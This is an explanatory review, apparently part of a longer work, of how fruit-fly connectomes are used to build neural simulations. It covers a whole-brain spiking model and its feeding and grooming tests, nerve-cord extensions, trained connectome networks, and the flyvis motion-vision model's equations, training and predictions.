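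Measuring every effect this way would take an impractical amount of data, since the brain has more than ten billion ordered pairs of neurons. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so the researchers use the connectome as a prior, meaning a set of expectations they can revise with data. The expected effect of one neuron on another is proportional to their signed synapse count. The prior allows more uncertainty for pairs with many synapses and very little for pairs with none.

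In simulated experiments, the prior cut the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. The test favoured the prior because the researchers had generated the simulated brain's true weights from the connectome, with some errors added. In a living fly, the benefit would depend on how closely synapse counts track real effects. Signals that travel outside the wiring, like those from the worm's RID neuron, would be among the hardest to detect, because the prior sets the expected effect there to zero. Real neurons are also nonlinear, so the measured effects would hold only for small disturbances and could change with the brain's state.

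### A spiking model of the whole brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, one of the simplest models of a spiking cell. Input pushes the neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires a spike if the voltage reaches a threshold. Every neuron in the model obeys the same two equations:

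dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is its current synaptic input. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, by

w = sign × synapse count × 0.275 mV

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV, then returns to −52 mV and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

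The model assumes the same unitary synapse strength, 0.275 mV, for every synapse in the brain. Shiu and colleagues fitted only this parameter, choosing it so that the motor neuron MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. The other constants came from earlier models and recordings of fly neurons.

With these values, the threshold is 7 mV above rest, so neurons without input stay silent. One spike through a connection of ten synapses raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most about 0.4 mV. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons in the model fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

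### Tests on feeding and grooming

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, using the motor neuron MN9 to lift the largest segment. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 with shuffled connection weights. This comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because the researchers had fitted the synapse strength to produce the same response.

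Other tests were more independent. The researchers used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate 106 cell types in living flies one at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would activate MN9, and ten of them did lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four had one. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but guessing that no type would have an effect would have been right about 92. The model also found ten of the 14 effective types with only one false positive, which is more informative than its overall accuracy.

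The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit MN9, though less completely than bitter-sensing neurons do. This conflicted with the earlier view that Ir94e neurons help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When Shiu and colleagues activated Ir94e neurons in real flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar solution but still did so to strong solution. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both.

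The model predicted that more than half of the neurons activated by sugar would also respond to water. The researchers tested six neurons that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, and silencing five of them in flies reduced that response. Silencing sugar-sensing neurons also reduced it, although previous work had implicated only water-sensing neurons.

The grooming tests show why a simulation can predict neural activity better than counting direct connections. Flies groom their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there are active. Two groups of these neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, aBN1: JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. Despite the similar counts, only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1 in the model, and calcium recordings from flies matched this result. In the simulation, JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that synapse onto aBN1,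 and silencing those three allowed JO-F to activate it. The researchers have not tested this explanation in flies.

Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions with experimental data were correct, or 84% without the 106-type screen, in which most types had no effect. Two of the failures have likely causes. The model failed to predict that activating a neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis. Phantom is probably inhibitory and may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which the model cannot reproduce because its neurons are silent at rest. The model also failed to predict that a neuron called Usnea is important for feeding. When Shiu and colleagues reduced an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was silenced, so Usnea may act through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

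The results depended little on the fitted constant, the unitary strength. Accuracy stayed between 85% and 88% when the researchers raised or lowered it by 30%, and at 88% or 89% when they made inhibition 50% stronger or weaker relative to excitation. Switching glutamate from inhibitory to excitatory mattered more. The inhibitory effects of the bitter-sensing and Ir94e neurons disappeared, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%.

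This tolerance seems to conflict with the earlier calculation in which changing one unitary strength turned an ON cell into an OFF cell. Part of the explanation is that most of these predictions were only about whether a neuron would respond, or whether a response would rise or fall. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They also changed the strengths of all synapses, or all inhibitory ones, together rather than varying those of individual cell types. The untrained worm model that did worse than guessing the average was tested on a harder task, because it had to predict the size of the response in every pair of neurons.

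### Simulating orientation tuning

Liew and colleagues used the same kind of whole-brain model to revisit Seung's predictions. They simulated dark bars at different angles by stimulating neurons just behind the photoreceptors, and measured how strongly neurons deeper in the optic lobe fired. The Dm3 and TmY cells were tuned to orientation, as Seung had predicted. Across the tuned neurons they analysed, preferred orientations differed by an average of 13.7 degrees from those suggested by the layout of the neurons' direct inputs.

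Because the simulation includes indirect routes, this agreement suggests that indirect routes do not overwhelm the direct ones, at least if all synapses are equally strong. But Seung's predictions and the simulation start from the same wiring, and Liew and colleagues made no recordings to check the result. Most T4 and T5 neurons, whose orientation tuning physiologists have measured, barely fired in the simulation. Liew and colleagues suggest that stationary bars were too weak a stimulus for these motion-detecting cells. Another possible cause is that the model treats every neuron as a spiking cell, while many neurons in the early stages of fly vision do not spike.

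The simulation also suggested that neighbouring neurons prefer similar orientations, forming a map like those in the visual cortex of cats. The original analysis of the outer part of the medulla, the second layer of the optic lobe, left out Dm3 cells, which made up 1,245 of the 1,710 neurons identified there. In an erratum, Liew and colleagues report that the map remains visible when they include Dm3 and a similar type, Dm15, although the two types add a prominent band to it.

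### Adding the nerve cord

The FlyWire map does not include the nerve cord, so Shiu and colleagues could not follow signals to the legs. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equations and constants to 172,433 cells from the female brain-and-cord map. The researchers stimulated 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and checked whether each one activated its target. They set the criteria for success in advance and repeated each test on a rewired network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners.

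Seven pathways met the criteria and stopped working in the rewired network. They include the responses to sugar and bitter tastes, and the pathway through which cells that detect approaching objects activate the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape jumps. Whether a pathway worked depended largely on its share of the target's input. Pathways that supplied at least 2% of an identified neuron's synapses could activate it at some level of stimulation, and those that supplied 0.03% or less could not.

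Some failures point to specific omissions in the connectome. In the model, the giant fibre did not activate the motor neuron for jumping, to which it makes only 13 chemical synapses. In the fly, the two cells are also joined by gap junctions, which the connectome omits. The modelled pathway worked once the researchers manually added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

The steering neuron DNa02 illustrates the problem with a silent network. In a walking fly, it shortens the strides of the legs on its own side, which turns the fly towards that side. The model had no leg activity to reduce, so DNa02 increased it instead and turned the simulated body the wrong way. DNa02 still counts among the seven successes because the criterion was stronger leg activity on the stimulated side. When each neuron also received about two random input spikes a second as background activity, DNa02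 did reduce leg activity on its own side, though by slightly less than the criterion required. The same background activity made the response to sugar too weak to pass.

The constants did not transfer perfectly between maps. Shiu and colleagues had chosen the synapse strength so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would strongly activate MN9. In the brain-and-cord model, that rate did not activate MN9, and 200 times a second made it fire only about twice a second. One likely reason is that the brain-and-cord map links a smaller share of its detected synapses to identified neurons. A synapse strength fitted to one connectome partly compensates for the synapses missing from it, so it can be too low for a connectome that is missing more.

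The model made a larger error for smell. In a real fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. In the model it activated 68%, mostly the same cells whatever the odour, and they kept firing after the input stopped. This happened because two groups of neurons in the antennal lobe, the first stage of odour processing, excited each other in a loop. Reducing the output of one group to 15% of its original strength brought the number of active Kenyon cells into a realistic range. Unlike in the feeding tests, an error in the strength of one class of synapse changed the behaviour of a whole brain region.

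### The untrained model in a simulated body

Minnick and colleagues also connected the network, without this correction, to a simulated fly body and placed it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. Over 20 runs in each arena, flies with the real wiring reached 95% of the sources on average. Flies with rewired networks reached 18%, and a random walk at the same speed reached about 7%.

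The difference is large, but much of the navigation came from hand-written rules. One rule compared the odour on the left and right sides of the head and turned the fly accordingly. The network controlled the strength of this rule through a number called the valence, which is positive when mushroom body output neurons that promote approach are more active than those that promote avoidance. The valence averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the rewired networks.

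In a smaller test with three sources, the researchers removed the mushroom body and fixed the valence at 1.44. The fly reached all three sources in every run. Fixing the valence let flies with rewired networks reach an average of 2.55 sources. With the real wiring, the mushroom body's output was nearly identical across all 180 runs. So the rewired flies failed mainly because their networks did not produce a strong approach signal, and the experiment does not show whether the fly's wiring can determine which way to turn.

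The body did let the researchers test the role of sensory feedback. When they replayed leg commands recorded from successful runs, but with the starting direction rotated by 30 degrees, the flies reached only 2% of the sources. With their senses working, the flies reached 94% from the same rotated start.

Minnick and colleagues then added a learning rule that weakened synapses from Kenyon cells whenever a simulated punishment signal was on. After training, flies that had approached an odour turned away from it. But punishment without the odour had the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were active all the time. The flies learned to associate the odour with punishment only after the researchers corrected the excitatory loop in the antennal lobe.

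### Connectomes trained on other tasks

Other researchers use a connectome as the architecture of an artificial neural network and train it to perform a task. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network based on FlyWire to control a simulated fly. They first trained it to imitate a conventional artificial network that could already control walking and flight, then improved it through trial and error. With the trained network, the simulated fly could walk, turn and fly. In the hardest turning test, its heading was off by 8.3 degrees on average, compared with 13.6 for a rewired network and 13.9 for a conventional one.

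This performance reveals little about how a fly walks. Training determined how sensory signals enter the network, how each neuron responds to its input and how the network's output becomes movement. FlyWire lacks the nerve cord, which contains the leg motor neurons, so a trained component replaced it. The network also treats glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that removed the effect of bitter tastes in Shiu and colleagues' model. The network could still control movement when Jin and colleagues removed the synapse counts and transmitter signs, so success at the task does not test whether the signs are correct.

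Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, departed further from biology by keeping only which neurons connect in the male fly's nervous system and training a new weight for each of about 25.6 million connections. The network learned to add whole numbers with sums up to 100, answering 93% of new problems correctly, compared with 68% for rewired networks. In a separate language task, which required matching descriptions to sequences of simulated touches on the legs, it scored 62%, compared with 44% for rewired networks.

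These comparisons suggest that some feature of the fly's wiring makes a network easier to train. That feature may be quite general, such as how often neurons connect in both directions. About 30% of the connections in the real network have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired ones, and Cho and colleagues did not test rewired networks that preserve this property. The trained network also cannot be checked against recordings of the real circuit doing the task, because flies do not add two-digit numbers.

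Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. By this standard, a walking controller is at most a simulation of the fly until someone compares its internal activity with that of real neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained the unknown parameters of their visual-system model, but they trained them on a task the real circuit performs and then compared the model's neurons with recordings from the same cell types.

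## How the visual-system model was built and trained

Lappalainen and colleagues released their model of the fly's motion vision as software called flyvis. It simulates 45,669 neurons in 721 columns, which cover the central visual field of the right eye. The connections between neurons stay fixed at measured values. The researchers found values for the unmeasured physiology by training the network to estimate motion in short film clips.

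### Two partial maps of the optic lobe

The model's wiring comes from two earlier reconstructions of the optic lobe, FIB-25 and FIB-19, not from FlyWire or the other whole-brain maps. Researchers at Janelia Research Campus made both using the ion-beam method. FIB-25 covers seven columns of the medulla. FIB-19 covers an entire optic lobe and includes detailed connections for the inputs to T4 and T5. Together they supplied 1,801 neurons.

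So few neurons are enough for a much larger model if every column has the same wiring. The researchers then needed only the average number of synapses from one cell type to another at each relative position, such as from an Mi9 neuron to the T4d neuron in its own column and to those in the surrounding columns. They copied each set of averages, called a filter, to all 721 columns to produce the full network.

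To calculate the filters, Lappalainen and colleagues had to know which column each neuron belonged to. People had already assigned columns to 830 neurons, none of them T5 cells. An algorithm placed the others. It used the neurons with known positions to estimate how many synapses two cell types share at each relative position. It then put each remaining neuron where its connections best matched those estimates, and repeated both steps with the enlarged set. When the researchers hid 90% of the known positions, the algorithm still put 64% of the 830 neurons in the right column.

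The researchers had to set several parts of the wiring by hand. Neither map includes the lamina, so its connections come from older studies. When both maps estimated the same connection, they used the larger estimate. They dropped connections that averaged less than one synapse, and filled gaps inside a filter with a single synapse. The reconstruction also lacked a known asymmetry in the synapses from Tm9 to T5, so they replaced that filter with a smooth curve centred on the published position. This correction matters because direction selectivity depends on such offsets.

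The model contains 64 of the 200 or more cell types in the optic lobe. It leaves out most neurons that spread across many columns, including the Dm family, because they were poorly traced in the maps. The Dm3 cells that Seung analysed are therefore missing. The model does include CT1, which also spreads across many columns. Because CT1's branches in different columns work almost independently, the model represents it as two types, one in the medulla and one in the lobula, each with a separate unit in every column. This brings the number of types used for counting parameters to 65. Lawf1 and Lawf2 have 123 cells each, and the other 63 types have one cell in each of the 721 columns, for a total of 63 × 721 + 2 × 123 = 45,669 model cells.

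### Signs, and what "wiring alone" means

Lappalainen and colleagues took most of the synapse signs from a study of which genes each cell type expresses. They converted transmitters to signs by the usual rule and treated histamine, another transmitter, as inhibitory. In a few cases they also considered the receiving cell. The photoreceptor R8 appears to release both acetylcholine and histamine, so they made its synapses inhibitory onto cell types that express a histamine receptor gene and excitatory onto the others. For a minority of cell types, nobody had data on the transmitter, so they guessed.

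The claim that flyvis predicts neural activity from wiring alone is shorthand, because the model also depends on gene expression, on the sorting of neurons into types and on a task that the researchers chose. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a referee objected to a similar claim in the original abstract because the training uses knowledge of what the circuit computes. In response, the researchers changed the abstract to refer to the activity underlying "a specified neural computation". Janelia's press release, *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* (2024), describes the ingredients as connectivity and "a guess at what the circuit is supposed to do". The shorthand is accurate in one respect, since the researchers used no recordings of neural activity to set the parameters.

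### The equations

Each neuron in flyvis has a single voltage, which changes according to

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + bᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ + eᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, τᵢ is its time constant and bᵢ is its resting potential, the voltage at which it settles without input. The term eᵢ is the brightness of the image at that point, which only photoreceptors receive. The sum adds up the synaptic input sᵢⱼ from every neuron j that connects to neuron i:

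sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ)

wᵢⱼ = α × σ × N

The function f leaves a positive voltage unchanged and sets a negative one to zero, so a neuron transmits more as its voltage rises above zero and nothing below that. The weight wᵢⱼ is the product of the unitary synapse strength α, the sign σ and the synapse count N. If α is 0.02, σ is −1 and N is 5, the weight is −0.1. A sending neuron at a voltage of 3 then contributes −0.3, and one at −3 contributes nothing.

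| Symbol | Meaning | Number of values | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | Time constant | 65, one per cell type | Trained |
| b | Resting potential | 65, one per cell type | Trained |
| α | Unitary synapse strength | 604, one per type-to-type connection | Trained |
| σ | Sign, +1 or −1 | 604, one per type-to-type connection | Fixed |
| N | Average synapse count | 2,355, one per type-to-type connection and relative position | Fixed |

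The counts determine the shape of each filter, and α scales the whole filter. Training can't make α negative, so it can remove a connection by setting α to zero but can't correct a wrong sign.

The time constants let the network compare current visual input with earlier input. The simulation advances in steps of 20 milliseconds, and in each step a neuron's voltage moves a fraction 20/τ of the way towards the value at which it would settle, where τ is the neuron's time constant in milliseconds. The voltage covers 40% of the distance in one step if the time constant is 50 milliseconds, but only 10% if it is 200 milliseconds, so a neuron with the longer time constant passes on a delayed and smoothed signal. The wiring does not include the delay that T4c needs, so training has to produce it.

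Voltages in the model have no physical unit. If the voltages of all Mi1 neurons doubled and the strength of every Mi1 synapse onto other types halved, the other neurons would receive exactly the same input. A trained value of α therefore means little without the activity of the sending cell, and comparing two values of α does not show whether an Mi1 synapse or a Tm3 synapse is stronger in the fly.

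### From two billion unknowns to 734

Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many parameters they would have to train under increasingly strict assumptions. They began with a network in which any neuron may connect to any other. For simplicity, they gave each of the 65 cell types a full set of 721 cells.

| Assumption added at each step | Calculation | Unknown parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None: every neuron has its own weights, time constant and resting potential | (65 × 721)² + 2 × 65 × 721 | 2,196,421,955 |
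| All columns are alike, so cells of a type share filters and physiology | 65² × 721 + 2 × 65 | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no further than five columns, which leaves 91 positions | 65² × 91 + 2 × 65 | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 known type-to-type connections exist | 604 × 91 + 2 × 65 | 55,094 |
| Synapse counts fix the shape of every filter | 604 + 2 × 65 | 734 |

The paper prints 55,185 for the fourth step, but the formula gives that number only with 605 connections.

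The largest reduction, by a factor of 721, comes from assuming that the eye is regular enough to treat all columns as alike, which the anatomy supports. The final step, from 55,094 unknowns to 734, uses measurements of which individual cells connect and by how many synapses. Knowing which cells connect accounts for most of this drop, because only 2,355 positions in the filters have any synapses, leaving 2,355 + 130 = 2,485 unknowns. The synapse counts then reduce these to 734.

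The number of unknown parameters depends on the number of cell types, not neurons, so the method could extend to much larger circuits. In their reply to the referees, Lappalainen and colleagues estimated that a model of the whole fly brain would have about 38,835, compared with almost 17 billion for an unconstrained network of the same size.

### The optic-flow task

Optic flow is the apparent movement of the brightness pattern in an image, with a direction and a speed at every point. The training clips come from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film whose dataset includes the true optic flow at every pixel.

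Lappalainen and colleagues used 23 clips of 20 to 50 frames, or less than 48 seconds of film in total. They converted the frames to grey and placed a hexagonal grid of 721 points, 31 across, over them. The average brightness of a 13-by-13-pixel square at each point is the input to the photoreceptors of one column. The grid covers less than half the width of a frame, so one frame provides several views. Turaga Lab's *Sintel*, a page of the software's documentation, lists three views per frame as the default.

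Each training example consisted of 19 consecutive frames, or about 0.8 seconds. The researchers randomly flipped the examples, rotated them along the axes of the grid, added noise, and changed the contrast and brightness. Rotation spread the film's movements over the six directions of the grid, so a bias toward sideways motion would not help the network.

At every time step, the network and a decoder attached to it estimate the optic flow in every column. Training minimizes the loss

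L = ‖Y − Ŷ‖

where Y is the true flow, Ŷ is the estimate, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared differences. To compare trained models, the researchers used the average end-point error, which is the distance between the tips of the true and estimated arrows, averaged over columns and time steps. If the true flow is (3, 0) and the estimate is (3, 4), the error is 4.

The trained models are not very good at this task. Their average error was about 5.3, and *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) reports an error of 5.77 for always predicting no motion. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared flyvis with conventional artificial networks on a slightly different measure. The ten best flyvis models improved on the no-motion prediction by 6%. A conventional network with the same number of trained parameters improved on it by 9%, and one with about a million parameters by 15%.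 The comparison may favor flyvis, because its models may have been trained on some of the test scenes, while the conventional networks were not. The released flyvis files do not record which clips were used for training, but Dhawan's best reconstruction suggests that they included 11 of the 16 test sequences.

A referee pointed out the same weakness. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that they used the task only to narrow down the parameters, and that the network's accuracy in estimating flow matters less than its accuracy in predicting neural activity. This is reasonable, since a fly doesn't need to report the speed of every point in a film. But it means that the task error is weak evidence of whether the model resembles a fly. Testing that requires recordings of neural activity.

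### Why the decoder cannot detect motion by itself

The decoder converts the activity of cells such as T4 and T5, which represent motion in the fly, into the two numbers per column that the task requires. It reads the voltages of 34 cell types from the medulla onwards and passes them through two layers of filters, each spanning five by five columns. Negative voltages count as zero, so the network cannot use signals that a real neuron could not transmit.

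The decoder receives only the voltages at a single moment. A still picture of an edge looks the same whether the edge is moving left or right, so a decoder that received only the current image could only guess the direction from what usually happens in the film. Any reliable information about direction has to come from the fly network, whose voltages also depend on earlier images.

The decoder has 7,427 parameters, about ten times as many as the fly network's 734, and the two train together. To check how much the decoder contributed, the researchers gave the fly network random parameters and trained only the decoder. The fully trained models had lower errors, so training the fly network does help. A referee pointed out that the improvement was small compared with the advantage of an unconstrained artificial network.

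The decoder also relies on some cell types more than others. When Lappalainen and colleagues replaced the activity of one cell type at a time with its average, the error rose most for the T4 subtypes. A referee suggested that training might therefore shape T4 more precisely than T5. The researchers did not test a decoder without access to T4.

### Training 50 models

Before each round of training, the network is shown a grey screen for half a second so that its voltages can settle. It then processes four clips at a time. The training program works backwards through the time steps to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. This method, backpropagation through time, needs equations in which small changes have gradual effects, so all-or-nothing spikes would make the calculation harder. Lappalainen and colleagues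 repeated the adjustment about 250,000 times for each model, using about a million clips drawn from the same 48 seconds of film.

All time constants start at 50 milliseconds, and the resting potentials start near 0.5. The starting value of α is 0.01 divided by the filter's average synapse count, so every type-to-type connection begins with the same average weight, regardless of how many synapses it contains.

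For 150,000 of the training steps, a second rule adjusted the resting potentials to keep every cell type active. It penalized average activity below a target much more heavily than activity above it. Without this rule, a cell type whose voltage stayed below zero would transmit nothing, and training would have no basis for strengthening or weakening its synapses. The rule also avoids the silence at rest that limited the whole-brain model of Shiu and colleagues. But the target was not based on any measurement, so the rule adds another assumption about physiology.

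The researchers trained 50 models because the wiring and the task might not determine the parameters uniquely, and training did produce different values. According to the paper, all 50 models began with the same parameter values, but according to the reply to the referees, each began at a random point. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) reports that the released files contain only the final parameters, so the starting values cannot be checked from them. In either case, the researchers gave each model the clips in a different order and with different random changes.

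### Simplifications

The neurons in flyvis do not spike. This suits the early visual system, but most other brain circuits rely on spikes. Lappalainen and colleagues argue that the method could still work for those circuits, because modellers often use the same equations to approximate the firing rates of spiking neurons.

Synapses act instantly in the model, so all delays come from the neurons' time constants. A neuron's signal can differ in strength from one target to another, but not in speed. Real synapses can also differ in speed if the receiving cells have different receptors. The model also adds inputs linearly, although some synapses in the real circuit act nonlinearly.

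The model has no electrical synapses. The researchers had used them to connect the compartments of an earlier version of CT1, but the simulated voltages often oscillated. The model also has no input from the central brain, and it leaves out neuromodulators even though a fly's behavioural state changes how its motion pathway responds.

Real columns differ, although the model treats them as identical. The best evidence available to Lappalainen and colleagues came from seven neighbouring columns, in which synapse counts varied by roughly 10%. Columns differ more in the pathways for colour and polarized light, for instance at the upper rim of the eye. Most experimenters average their recordings over many cells of a type, so the published data would rarely reveal errors that this assumption causes in individual neurons.

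### Training on a different task

One referee asked how much the results depended on choosing motion detection as the training task. Lappalainen and colleagues responded by training the same network to reproduce its input image. These models predicted the responses of real neurons no better than models with random parameters. Copying an image does not require comparing it with earlier ones, so the network can learn this task without developing the delays that motion detection needs.

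In a 2024 conference abstract, *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling*, Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the networks on a variety of visual tasks. The networks learned many of them, but only tasks that involved motion reliably led to accurate direction selectivity. The content of the images mattered much less. When the researchers varied the statistics of artificial scenes, direction selectivity stayed accurate over a wide range of settings. Lappalainen's dissertation, *From Connectome to Computation* (2026), still lists the systematic comparison of tasks as ongoing work.

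These results show that the method can work without recordings only for some circuits. Long before flyvis was built, physiologists had established that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, and that knowledge guided the choice of training task. For a circuit whose function is unknown, researchers would have to guess the task. Successful training would not confirm the guess, because a model with the fly's wiring can also learn tasks that lead to wrong predictions.

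## What the visual-system model predicted, and which measurements it needed

Lappalainen and colleagues set the parameters of flyvis without recordings, so they could use recordings to test it. They simulated stimuli that experimenters had shown to flies and compared the responses with the results of 26 earlier studies, concentrating on the ten of their 50 trained models with the lowest task error. The models reliably predicted whether a cell prefers increases or decreases in light. They predicted a cell's preferred direction of motion less reliably, and correct predictions required more of the connectome and sometimes a recording.

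### ON and OFF preferences

In the first test, the simulated eye saw a grey screen for a second and then a disc, six columns in radius, that was white (an ON flash) or black (an OFF flash) for another second. The researchers summarized each cell type's response with a flash response index:

FRI = (r_ON − r_OFF) / (r_ON + r_OFF)

Here r_ON is the cell's highest voltage during the ON flash plus the absolute value of its lowest voltage across both flashes, and r_OFF is the same for the OFF flash. Suppose a cell's voltage peaks at 3 during the ON flash and 1 during the OFF flash, and its lowest value across both is −1. Then r_ON is 4, r_OFF is 2, and the index is 2/6, or about 0.33. A positive index marks an ON cell, and a negative index marks an OFF cell.

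Physiologists had established the preferences of 32 of the model's 65 cell types (counting CT1 twice). The median index across the ensemble had the correct sign for all 32, and the model with the lowest task error had the correct sign for 30. Guessing would get about 16 right. The ensemble also predicts the preferences of the other 33 types, and Lappalainen and colleagues suggest trusting these predictions more where the models agree.

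The index shows only which flash depolarizes a cell more. The lamina cells L1 and L2 respond to both increases and decreases in light, and a referee objected when the first manuscript listed them as OFF-selective. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that by "OFF-selective" they meant only that these cells depolarize when light decreases.

Networks with the fly's wiring and synapse signs but random physiology also passed this test, so the perfect score is poor evidence that training found realistic parameters. The test was fairly easy because the signs along a pathway often determine whether a cell is ON or OFF. Photoreceptors inhibit L1, and L1 inhibits Mi1, so light hyperpolarizes L1 and depolarizes Mi1, making Mi1 an ON cell whatever the exact synapse strengths. The strengths matter when a cell receives both excitation and inhibition from cells with the same preference, as in the earlier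 example, where tripling one of these inputs turned an ON cell into an OFF cell.

### Direction selectivity

For the second test, the researchers moved bright and dark edges across the simulated eye in 12 directions, at six speeds from about 14 to 145 degrees per second. For one speed and one kind of edge, the direction selectivity index is

DSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

where r(θ) is the cell's peak response to motion in direction θ, with negative voltages counted as zero. Each term in the upper sum is an arrow that points in the direction of motion and is as long as the response. If a cell responds equally in all directions, the arrows cancel and the index is 0. If it responds to only one direction, the index is 1. With four directions and responses of 4 to upward motion, 1 to downward motion and 2 to each side, the sideways arrows cancel, an upward arrow of length 3 remains, and the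 index is 3/9.

Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted the index by averaging it over the six speeds and dividing by the cell's total response to bright or dark edges, whichever was larger. A cell that responds strongly to bright edges and only faintly to dark ones therefore gets a low index for dark edges, even if its faint response is very selective.

In the ensemble, T4 cells were selective for moving bright edges and T5 cells for moving dark edges, as in the fly. Their main inputs (Mi1, Tm3, Mi4, Mi9, Tm1, Tm2, Tm4, Tm9 and CT1) were not direction-selective, which also matches recordings.

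Unlike the flash test result, this result could not have been predicted from each cell's direct inputs. A cell needs asymmetric input from more than one column to detect direction, and 19 of the model's cell types have such input. Only 12 of them became direction-selective: the eight subtypes of T4 and T5, plus TmY3, TmY4, TmY5a and TmY18. The other seven, including Tm3, Tm4 and T2, did not. The distance between a cell's inputs did not reliably predict how selective it became.

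The predictions were worse for T5 than for T4. Real T5 cells do not respond to moving bright edges, but in many of the models they did. All four T4 subtypes responded more strongly to the correct kind of edge, compared with three of the four T5 subtypes. In reply to two referees, the researchers showed that the unwanted response was very weak in models that already had the correct flash responses and preferred directions, but choosing those models requires recordings. In the final round of review, one referee still asked why the method works better for T4, which the published discussion does not explain. The decoder's reliance on T4 may be part of the reason.

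### Three solutions for T4c

The direction selectivity index measures how selective a cell is but not which direction it prefers, and the 50 models differed in preferred direction. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated T4c's response to clips from *Sintel* in every model. They then used an algorithm to place the models on a two-dimensional map, with models that responded similarly close together, and looked for clusters.

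They found three clusters. In the first, T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in the fly. In the second it preferred downward motion, and in the third it had no preferred direction. The clusters' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively.

The difference between the upward and downward solutions comes from Mi4 and Mi9, two types of inhibitory cell that connect to T4c on opposite sides of its centre. In the fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 an OFF cell, so a bright edge activates Mi4, which inhibits T4c from above and weakens its response to downward motion. In the models that predicted the wrong direction, these roles were reversed. A bright edge activated Mi9, which inhibited T4c from below and suppressed its response to upward motion instead.

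All these models have the same synapse counts and signs, so physiology alone can reverse T4c's preferred direction. It can also reverse the ON or OFF preference of Mi4 and Mi9, even though synapse signs usually determine that preference. Mi4 and Mi9 inhibit each other, which may be why they reverse together.

Because these properties are linked, one recording can determine several of them. If a recording shows that T4c prefers upward motion, modellers can discard the other two clusters, and the remaining models have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. Recording from Mi4 or Mi9 would likewise help to identify T4c's preferred direction. Researchers already knew all three preferences, so this example demonstrates the procedure but is not yet a new prediction.

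In the *Peer Review File*, one referee argued that if researchers must know how T4 behaves before they can identify the realistic models, then wiring and task are not enough even in this well-studied circuit. The referee called this a potentially serious limitation, because the necessary recording might be hard to get in other circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues agreed that wiring and task are unlikely to identify a unique model in general. They did not consider this a limitation of the method, because without the method an experimenter would have no short list of hypotheses to choose from. They also pointed out that the correct cluster had the lowest task error, so a modeller could have ranked it first without any recording.

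The evidence for ranking models by task error is suggestive but limited. Across the ensemble, models with lower task error had more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs (r = 0.60), so task error accounts for about 36% of the variation in that realism. But a T4c cell that prefers downward motion can have exactly the same direction selectivity index as one that prefers upward motion, so the correlation does not show that task error distinguishes between models that differ in this way. The evidence that it does is the difference between task errors of 5.297 and 5.316, which is less than 0.4%. Few people would reject a hypothesis about an unfamiliar circuit because of such a small difference. Other researchers have since analysed all 50 models in more detail.

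### How the models detect motion

A simulation lets researchers read the input current from every connection. To study the mechanism in T4, Lappalainen and colleagues selected models in which the cell and its inputs had the correct preferences. In these models, Mi1 and Tm3 excite T4c quickly at its centre, while Mi4 and CT1 inhibit it from above with a delay. The timing of Mi4's inhibition accounts for most of the difference between the responses to upward and downward motion. This agrees with the mechanism physiologists had found in voltage recordings, although the modellers had used recordings to select the models.

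The models also predict that T4 cells with the same preferred direction excite one another, which strengthens their response when a large part of the scene moves the same way. Most earlier work on T4 had overlooked this and concentrated on signals from earlier stages. T5 works similarly in the models, with delayed inhibition from CT1 and a further contribution from the timing of excitation from Tm9.

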